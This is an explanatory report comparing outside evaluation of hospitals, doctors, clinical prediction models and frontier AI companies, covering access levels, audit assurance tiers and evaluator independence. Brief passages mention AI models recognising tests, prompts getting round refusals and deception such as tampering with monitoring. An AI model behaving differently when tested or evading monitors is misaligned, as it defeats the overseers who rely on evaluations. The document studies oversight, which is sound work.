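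Two independent reviews are better than one, and the fixed threshold makes it harder for anyone to change the pass mark later. However, even if the true rate of serious events were 2%, a group of 100 patients would have none about 13% of the time. Acne creams are far less dangerous than blood thinners, so a small first stage is easier to defend here than it was for Doctronic. Nolla is still partly judging itself, because one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also its chief medical adviser.

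The state also seems to be looking for evaluators beyond the companies. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new programme includes outside evaluators. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) says the AI office has signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back. Hospital systems may want to buy such tools or compete with the companies that make them, so they aren't neutral either. But they treat many of the state's patients when something goes wrong, and their records could show whether people whose prescriptions an AI renewed later came in with bleeding ulcers.

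## Observational studies of inspection, recertification and outside testing

Researchers have long studied inspectors of hospitals and doctors by comparing patient outcomes under different kinds of inspection, or under none. Utah will be using the same method if it searches hospital records for bleeding ulcers. The Kenyan trial assigned inspections at random, but most studies of real inspectors are observational, so the hospitals or doctors they compare may have differed to begin with.

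An assessment can be useful by tracking the quality of care, with better marks going to hospitals or doctors whose patients do better, or by improving that quality. It may do one without the other.

### Private accreditors and state inspectors

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals. Private accreditors inspected 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063. The table shows results adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for the hospital's size, location and type.

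| | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of the hospital, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little strong. Accredited hospitals had four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. This difference fell short of significance only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold to allow for making four comparisons. It would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it.

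But the two groups of hospitals were very different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 74% were "critical access" hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural. Among those accredited by the Joint Commission, the figures were 34% and 12%. Statistical adjustment can't reliably correct for differences this large. Lam and colleagues expected well-funded hospitals to choose accreditation more often, which would make accreditation look better than it is.

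Every hospital in the study had an inspector, so the results can't show whether inspection helps. They can only show whether patients do better when the hospital chooses and pays its inspector or when the state sends one. State inspection was not linked to fewer deaths, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that state inspectors might be stricter. However, both kinds of inspector mostly check staffing, buildings and procedures, and a hospital can improve its scores on those without saving lives.

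Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon who disputed the study, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and some of the favourable research comes from the accreditors. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited hospitals with others on measures such as whether patients received recommended treatments. Accredited hospitals did slightly better, but most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, an accreditor.

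Independent reviewers have been more cautious. Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, called the evidence that accreditation is effective sparse. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit and five reported none. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from only two programmes, one American and one Danish.

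Results from other countries conflict. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) reports that fewer patients died of heart attacks and strokes once their hospitals were accredited. But it compares the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so a general improvement in treatment could explain the drop. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (2021) found somewhat lower heart-attack mortality at accredited Korean hospitals, but no benefit for readmissions or length of stay.

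*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) has a stronger design, because it compares trends over time and includes a control group. Accreditation brought no consistent improvement, and deaths in hospital may have risen. Accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but the researchers doubted that this was the whole explanation, because deaths from heart attacks also rose. These studies are too mixed to show whether accreditation saves lives.

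### The week of the visit

The best evidence that inspection affects patients comes from comparing admissions to the same hospitals during inspections and at other times. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied Joint Commission visits to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared 244,787 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Patients don't know when inspectors will come, so the two groups should be similar, and they were similar on every characteristic the researchers checked.

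Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the difference was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). The researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates gave a larger drop in mortality than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

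The effect is small, and its cause is unknown. Infections, deaths from cardiac arrest and the other safety measures didn't change significantly. Senior doctors might have spent more time on the wards, or staff might have been more careful in ways those measures don't detect.

Mortality returned to its previous level when the inspectors left. This suggests that hospitals can do slightly better than usual, but not that they could keep it up all year. If a visit every three years lowers mortality only in the week it takes place, or about one week in 156, the average reduction over the whole period would be less than one death per 100,000 admissions.

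Inspections may also improve care during the rest of the year, because a hospital that expects an inspector at any moment may train its staff better and maintain its equipment. Barnett and colleagues couldn't detect this benefit, because it would lower mortality in the comparison weeks as well.

The result also implies that, if staff behave differently during the visit, inspectors are assessing better care than patients normally receive. An AI model that recognises a test creates a similar problem. In both cases, the evaluator should compare what it sees during the assessment with records from normal operation. Advance warning makes the problem worse. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026), which runs Medicare, says some accreditors have been telling facilities about inspections in advance, against its policy.

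### What the second inspectors found

Medicare's look-behind inspections directly measure what accreditors miss. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the latest figures. In the 2019 fiscal year, state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 48 of 99 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed at least one in 42 of the 48. From October 2019 to March 2020, they found serious deficiencies in 19 of 40 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed at least one in 18 of the 19.

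CMS calculates the "disparity rate" as the share of all hospitals visited where accreditors missed at least some of the serious problems that state inspectors found. The rate was 42% in 2019 and 45% in 2020. Among only the hospitals where state inspectors found serious problems, the share was about nine in ten.

GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) similarly concluded that the Joint Commission's earlier inspections had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors found serious deficiencies.

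The 60-day gap between the two inspections is one reason not to treat these figures as a measure of how lenient accreditors are, but there are others. The samples are small, especially for the smaller accreditors. A single missed deficiency makes the whole inspection count as a failure. Many of the missed problems concerned fire safety, such as sprinklers and smoke barriers. Over the two years, accreditors missed a serious building or fire safety problem in 27% of hospitals, and a serious problem with care or other health matters in 25%.

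The biggest limitation is that CMS reports how often accreditors missed serious problems that state inspectors found, but not the reverse. If every hospital had four serious problems, and each team had an independent 15% chance of finding each one, state inspectors would find at least one in 48% of hospitals, and the accreditor would miss at least one of the state's findings in 42% of all hospitals. These are almost exactly the real figures for 2019, even though the two teams in the example are equally good at finding problems.

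Nobody knows whether real inspections are this unreliable, but the example shows that the figures don't prove accreditors are worse inspectors than the states. The figures do show that one inspection, by either team, can miss a lot, which matters because inspections are infrequent. If inspections happen every three years and each has a 15% chance of catching a fault, then by the earlier formula the fault would last more than 18 years on average, unless someone else found it.

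Complaints, sometimes from a patient or a nurse, can bring up problems that routine inspections don't emphasise. When state agencies investigated complaints at accredited hospitals between 2019 and 2021, they cited 1,210 serious deficiencies, most commonly in patients' rights (388), nursing (206) and infection control (144). Investigators go to these hospitals because someone has reported a problem, so the counts don't measure how common such problems are.

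State inspectors have made no look-behind inspections since March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. In June 2026, CMS finalised the Medicare reform it had proposed in 2024. The rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), takes effect in June 2027 and limits the consulting that accreditors sell to hospitals. According to the American Hospital Association, it also phases out look-behind inspections, and state agencies will instead accompany accreditors on their visits.

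This spares hospitals a second full inspection, but it gives up the blinding. An observer who accompanies the accreditor can judge its technique, but may look where the accreditor looks and miss the same things.

### Examinations and appraisals for doctors

Studies of recertification tend to provide better evidence on whether it tracks the quality of care than on whether it improves care. In 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private body that certifies specialists, created a natural experiment by requiring newly certified doctors to renew their certificates every ten years. Doctors certified before then kept theirs for life.

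In 2014, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with 974 certified in 1989, who didn't. The requirement made no detectable difference to how often the doctors' Medicare patients went into hospital for conditions that good outpatient care can often prevent. However, the cost of care grew about 2.5% less for patients whose doctors had to recertify. The two groups were certified only two years apart, so they were probably alike in most other ways. But some of the 1989 group recertified voluntarily, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

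Another study from the same year, by Hayes and colleagues, compared 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals. Those with lifetime certificates did as well on ten measures of care as those who had to recertify. The study included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Examination scores do seem to be related to patient outcomes. In 2021, Gray's team studied 1,410 internists who had taken the recertification examination and 48,632 visits by patients with new symptoms that can be hard to diagnose. There were 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits in the following 90 days among patients of doctors who scored in the top third on questions about diagnosis than among patients of those in the bottom third.

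A 2024 study by Gray and colleagues compared newly trained hospital doctors' scores on their first certification examination with ratings by their training programmes, based on watching them work. It covered 6,898 doctors and about 455,000 admissions. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the examination were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. The programmes' ratings showed no such association with patients' outcomes.

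That is some of the most direct evidence that a standardised outside test can measure something that daily supervisors miss, but it concerns first certification, not recertification. Supervisors may also avoid giving low ratings to trainees they know, which would leave little variation in the ratings to study. The ABIM, whose researchers led these studies, also earns money from the examinations, so an independent replication would be useful.

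Even if doctors with higher examination scores give better care, requiring doctors to retake the examination may not improve care. A doctor who scores badly on diagnosis may study the subject, or may learn only enough to pass next time. The 2014 comparisons tested the requirement itself and found little benefit.

There is less evidence on British revalidation. In a large evaluation for the General Medical Council, published in 2018, only about four in ten appraised doctors said their latest appraisal had led them to change anything. Doctors may overstate or forget such changes, and the survey didn't measure whether patients benefited. Gutacker and colleagues (2019) found in English hospital records that senior doctors became more likely to stop practising once revalidation began. It is unclear whether the doctors who left had been giving worse care, so their leaving could have been a benefit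 or a loss.

Revalidation covered every practising doctor within a few years, so there is no lasting comparison group. The Council could have learned much more by choosing at random which doctors were revalidated first and following their patients.

### When somebody else tests a prediction model

Hospitals use many statistical models to predict which patients will become seriously ill. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the illness got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

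*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) followed up 127 newly published models. Only 32 (25%) had been tested on a separate group of patients, and only 22 (17%) had been tested this way by entirely different researchers. The AUC usually fell in the new test, by a median of 0.05. It fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none.

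The median drop was 0.04 when some of the original researchers ran the new test and 0.05 when entirely different people ran it. This suggests that who runs the test matters less than whether the patients are new, so the drop isn't proof that developers flatter their own models. The comparison isn't perfect, since outsiders may choose to test different models from those that developers retest.

There are three main explanations for a gap between a developer's result and an outsider's.

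*Bias in the developer's test* can arise without dishonesty. A model tends to do best on the patients used to build it, because it has partly learned their peculiarities. Developers may also leave out patients with incomplete records, or count a prediction as correct when it came too late to help. *Different patients* can lower the result even if the first test was flawless, because a model built in a city hospital may do worse among older, sicker people elsewhere. *Change over time* in treatments, record-keeping or diseases can also lower it.

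An evaluator can separate these by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a vendor sells a program that predicts which patients on blood thinners will bleed, and an outside team tests it in stages.

| Test (invented results) | AUC | Loss at this step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test at hospital A, 2019 | 0.80 | | |
| Outside team, other patients from hospital A, 2019 | 0.74 | 0.06 | Bias in the vendor's test |
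| Outside team, hospital B, 2019 | 0.68 | 0.06 | Different patients |
| Outside team, hospital B, 2026 | 0.65 | 0.03 | Change over time |

If the team had run only the last test, it would have known that the program had lost 0.15 but not why. Each cause has a different remedy. The vendor can correct a biased test, hospital B may need a version trained on its own patients, and an outdated model needs updating. Independence helps mainly with the biased test. The vendor could detect the other two problems itself if it tested the program honestly at hospital B.

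Few real studies separate the causes this cleanly, but an indirect test is whether models from poorly designed studies lose more performance when retested. Among published clinical prediction models, those with serious flaws in their development lost a median of 11.7% of their ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, compared with 0.9% for those developed with sound methods. This suggests that bias accounts for much of the decline, although only about 4% of the models were in the sound group.

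### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital AI system examined a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, supplied the model, which scored patients' risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders published a large test of it.

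In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported such a test at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one case.

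The same study suggests a possible cause of the gap. The AUC of 0.63 was based only on scores from before sepsis began. When the researchers also included scores from the first three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. Both calculations used the same hospital, patients and period, so the choice of which scores to include was enough to produce a gap of this size. This doesn't prove that Epic's tests had exactly this flaw.

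In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to test for or treat an infection. The model then did no better, or barely better, than chance. It seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. This is another case of correlated failure, because a warning system that relies on doctors' suspicions will tend to miss the same patients they do.

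The other two explanations also played a part. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. In spring 2020, as Covid-19 patients arrived, alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and Michigan turned its alerts off.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, saying hospitals needed to tune the model to their own patients. In 2022 the company released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The outside test probably led to a better product, but only after the original had been in use for years.

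A model with a poor AUC can still be useful. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) let emergency doctors and pharmacists see the Epic sepsis model's alerts for some patients but not others. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Speeding up treatment in an emergency department is easier than spotting unsuspected sepsis on a ward, and a hospital needs to know which task a vendor's figure refers to.

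### Tests that include the user

Language models can do well in an outside test without helping the people who use them. In a study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked.

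Here, the same independent team ran both tests on the same scenarios within the same period, so none of the three explanations accounts for the gap. It arose because people left out important details or misunderstood the replies. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at eliciting missing details, but even a fully independent evaluator will miss this kind of failure if it tests only the model.

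### Medication reviews in the NHS

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on a task close to the invented clinic's. The system used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to read patients' records, flag unsafe prescribing and suggest what to do. The researchers, several of them from a British government AI team, chose 300 patients from a health-record database covering more than two million adults in north-west England, deliberately including many complicated cases. After they removed unusable records, 277 patients remained.

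An experienced clinician who had no part in developing the system graded its output. The system flagged all 206 patients who, in the clinician's judgment, had a problem that needed action, and it cleared 59 of the 71 without one. This is excellent by the usual measures, with 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity.

But the clinician also checked whether the system had identified the right problems and proposed the right remedy. By that standard, its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. For example, one woman was taking two strengths of the same blood-pressure drug, and the system recommended stopping one. Her doctor had prescribed both on purpose, because no single tablet contained the dose she needed.

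The researchers counted 178 failures. Only 14% were factual errors, such as mistaking what a drug contained. In most of the rest, the system had the relevant medical knowledge but failed to apply it correctly to the patient's circumstances, or acted when it should have requested more information. An experienced clinician classified the failures and judged that about 92% would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and one could have caused severe harm.

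The team that built the system also ran the study, and only the grading was separate, so the study doesn't compare a developer's result with an outsider's. The team still published the unflattering 46.9% and described 45 failures in detail, which shows that developers can test their own work rigorously if they choose to.

The clinician was separate from the developers, but this couldn't fix a weakness in the grading, which was that the clinician saw the system's answer while reviewing each case. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran the system ten times on each patient. Its answers often varied, especially for patients it had first cleared, whom it cleared again only 63% of the time. From these figures they calculated that the system should have agreed with the clinician on about 87.8% of patients. The actual figure was 95.7%, apparently because the clinician tended to accept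 whichever answer was shown. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the system performed worse than the headline figures indicate.

The clinician also worked from the same coded records as the system, with no free-text notes or letters, so the study could not detect errors caused by gaps in those records.

The same anchoring affects the study's comparison of models. The researchers turned the clinician's feedback into an answer key and had an AI judge score several models against it. The original model came first with 0.459 out of 1, while a medical model from Google scored 0.239. The original model may well be better, but it had an unfair advantage because the clinician had given that feedback in response to its output, and it had also helped to write the answer key.

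The system's average score also varied with the patients it was tested on. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients on four drugs or fewer and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. A vendor that tested it on the first group and an outsider that tested it on the second would get very different results, even if both were honest. For a fair comparison, both would have to report results separately by patient complexity.

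## How frontier AI companies are evaluated, and what evaluators disclose

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model without relying on Epic, because their own hospital used the software and held the patients' records. Evaluators of the most capable general AI models, known as *frontier* models, have to rely on the developer. It holds the unreleased versions, the training data and the results of its own tests, and it employs the people who know where the problems are. The developer also largely decides how much of this outsiders can see.

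Companies and politicians promised much more outside evaluation during 2026, and six companies have told the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors' findings will depend on their access. Who hires them and what their contracts let them publish will affect what the public learns.

### What evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output. With *grey-box* access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. With *white-box* access, they can examine everything inside the model and retrain it to see what it is capable of.

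The level of access evaluators have to a model matters most when a test finds no dangerous capability. If the public version of a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has only been trained to refuse, and someone may later find a prompt that gets around the refusal. If the developer gives evaluators a version that doesn't refuse, they can measure the skill directly.

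According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators typically get only days to test a model. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers may not learn even how long evaluators had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had only the access any customer has, under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Some developers mentioned outside evaluators in their published reports without naming them.

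Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and one who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and non-disclosure agreements, could address most of these concerns. Non-disclosure agreements need particular care, though, because wording that protects a trade secret can also keep an embarrassing result out of the evaluator's report.

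The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. It calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

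### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both conclude "we found no serious problems", so Brundage and colleagues want every audit labelled with how much confidence it justifies. They propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for this. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
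|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems, some of their internal workings, safety records and staff | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
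| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company claims that none of its models can help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks trying to get such help from one model and fails. She can report that result, but she is largely taking the company's word about everything else, including whether its customers use the version she tested.

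At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that they do. She also repeats some of the company's own tests and asks staff whether managers followed the test results when deciding to release the model. But she sees only a sample, and the company may have a more capable model that it hasn't mentioned. At AAL-3, she accounts for the company's computing power much as a financial auditor accounts for cash, so a large secret training run should show up as a gap. At AAL-4, she assumes the company is trying to cheat and relies on tamper-evident records from the hardware. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

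They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

Their most useful warning is that an audit can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor may examine a company's public product while its staff use a riskier model internally. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous in combination. A company may guard its public service well but store the model where thieves can copy it. The clinic's evaluator would make the same kind of mistake if she tested the renewal software thoroughly but never learned that staff had switched off its dose limit.

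Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. One proposal is for each audit to list the conditions it depends on, and for its conclusions to lapse when those conditions change. Interviewing staff once or twice a year might be enough, but software would check for changes daily, and a new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. This would remove much of the delay that comes with yearly visits, but there is no agreement on how large a change should cancel an audit certificate.

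*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI, and who therefore stand to gain if companies buy more audits. But the paper openly acknowledged the field's limits, estimating that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### Rules for keeping evaluators independent

Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their safeguards from financial auditing. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, their firms could not sell it consulting, and fees could not depend on the result. People moving between an audit firm and a company it audits would have to wait out a cooling-off period. An oversight body would inspect the audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can discipline auditors of American public companies.

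Financial auditing's limits on fee dependence are hard to apply to a field as small as frontier AI. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. If one firm audited all six companies that have made pledges to the White House, for equal fees and with no other clients, each would provide about 17%. Even with the whole market, the firm would exceed both thresholds, so it would need a looser limit or substantial income from other work.

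Many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts join an audit in a narrow technical role if they disclosed the tie and didn't lead the audit. This is a reasonable compromise because auditors need to understand how these companies train models, although the audit's outcome may still depend on the technical questions these experts answer.

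Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, founded the AI Evaluator Forum with seven other organisations in December 2025. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment may not depend on the findings. Evaluators must choose their own methods, have enough technical access to answer their question, and disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist helps them report whether they met the conditions.

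METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the AEF-1 checklist. It improves on a system in which readers might not know who did the evaluation. But much of it relies on disclosure, and in the coin-jar experiment disclosure didn't stop people from giving and following bad advice.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, the Forum published an open letter on how to do it. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

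- Frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them and don't pay them according to their findings. The evaluators have full editorial control.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. The company can remove material only for a limited time, and only for specific reasons such as security or customers' privacy.
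- The company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The third condition would probably change current practice the most. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company released a model before finishing its own safety tests. Under a typical confidential contract, the company might cut that finding as commercially sensitive. Under the letter's terms, the company could delay publishing a detail that would help hackers, but it couldn't cut the finding for being embarrassing.

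The letter is not binding, and many of its signatories lead organisations that could become embedded evaluators. The signatories acknowledge that embedded evaluators can't replace other kinds of oversight, and also ask companies for more public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

### Verifiers licensed by the state

Legislators have a different model, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO). The state decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps terrorists, and licenses private bodies to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for this model, which is that officials understand the technology less well than the companies do and fixed rules soon go out of date. Competing private verifiers could keep technical standards current, while the state would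 keep the power to license them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A similar bill in California failed in 2026, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

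It isn't entirely clear what an IVO would check. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the non-profit that turned the IVO idea into model legislation, compares the check to a crash test of the product, not an audit of whether the company kept its promises. In AI Frontiers' account of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would audit the company's risk management. A company can manage risk exactly as it promised and still release a dangerous model, so a good verifier would need to check both the model and the company's risk management.

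The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their IVO, as medical device makers choose their notified body in Europe. If Connecticut approves five, a developer that expects a bad report from one can try four others. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was too lenient, but it would first have to discover the leniency.

A certificate can also protect the company that bought it. In Connecticut, it would help the company defend itself in court but not give it complete immunity. That may encourage companies to volunteer for assessment, but someone harmed by an AI would then have to argue against an official-looking document that the defendant had paid for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

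### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

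*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

Each company hires its own auditor. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That wording could cover anything from a three-week test of one model to continuous monitoring of the whole company. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who started on 31 December would have a month before the board committee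 was due to meet, enough for a short AAL-1 audit but not for the months of work that AAL-2 requires.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. One practical advantage of the accord over the FRONTIER Act is that the companies have already agreed to it. It should also bring an outsider's findings to directors who might otherwise hear only from their own staff. But the terms that Rugaber and colleagues report include nothing about publishing those findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

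### Conflicts of interest that the rules miss

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators are less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between the Forum's members, AI companies and the charities that fund much of the field. People involved with the Forum replied by directing him to AEF-1, which he then went through clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

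#### Recent jobs and job offers

The AEF-1 checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or is about to join it can answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually consider past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while helping to assess the company before it went public, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI, but the checklist did not mention the earlier job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o, a model he had helped OpenAI assess.

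Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but his source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would surely cover a pending job offer. However, evaluators have to decide what counts as relevant under a general requirement, and a specific question about the past four years would be much harder to overlook.

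Disclosing the job talks also didn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it even if readers know about the talks. A stricter rule would have taken that person off the assessment, but with so few qualified people, the evaluation might have been slower or less expert.

#### Rivals with a stake

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman notes that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The worry in this case is that an evaluator partly owned by a rival might be too harsh on OpenAI or might learn its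 secrets.

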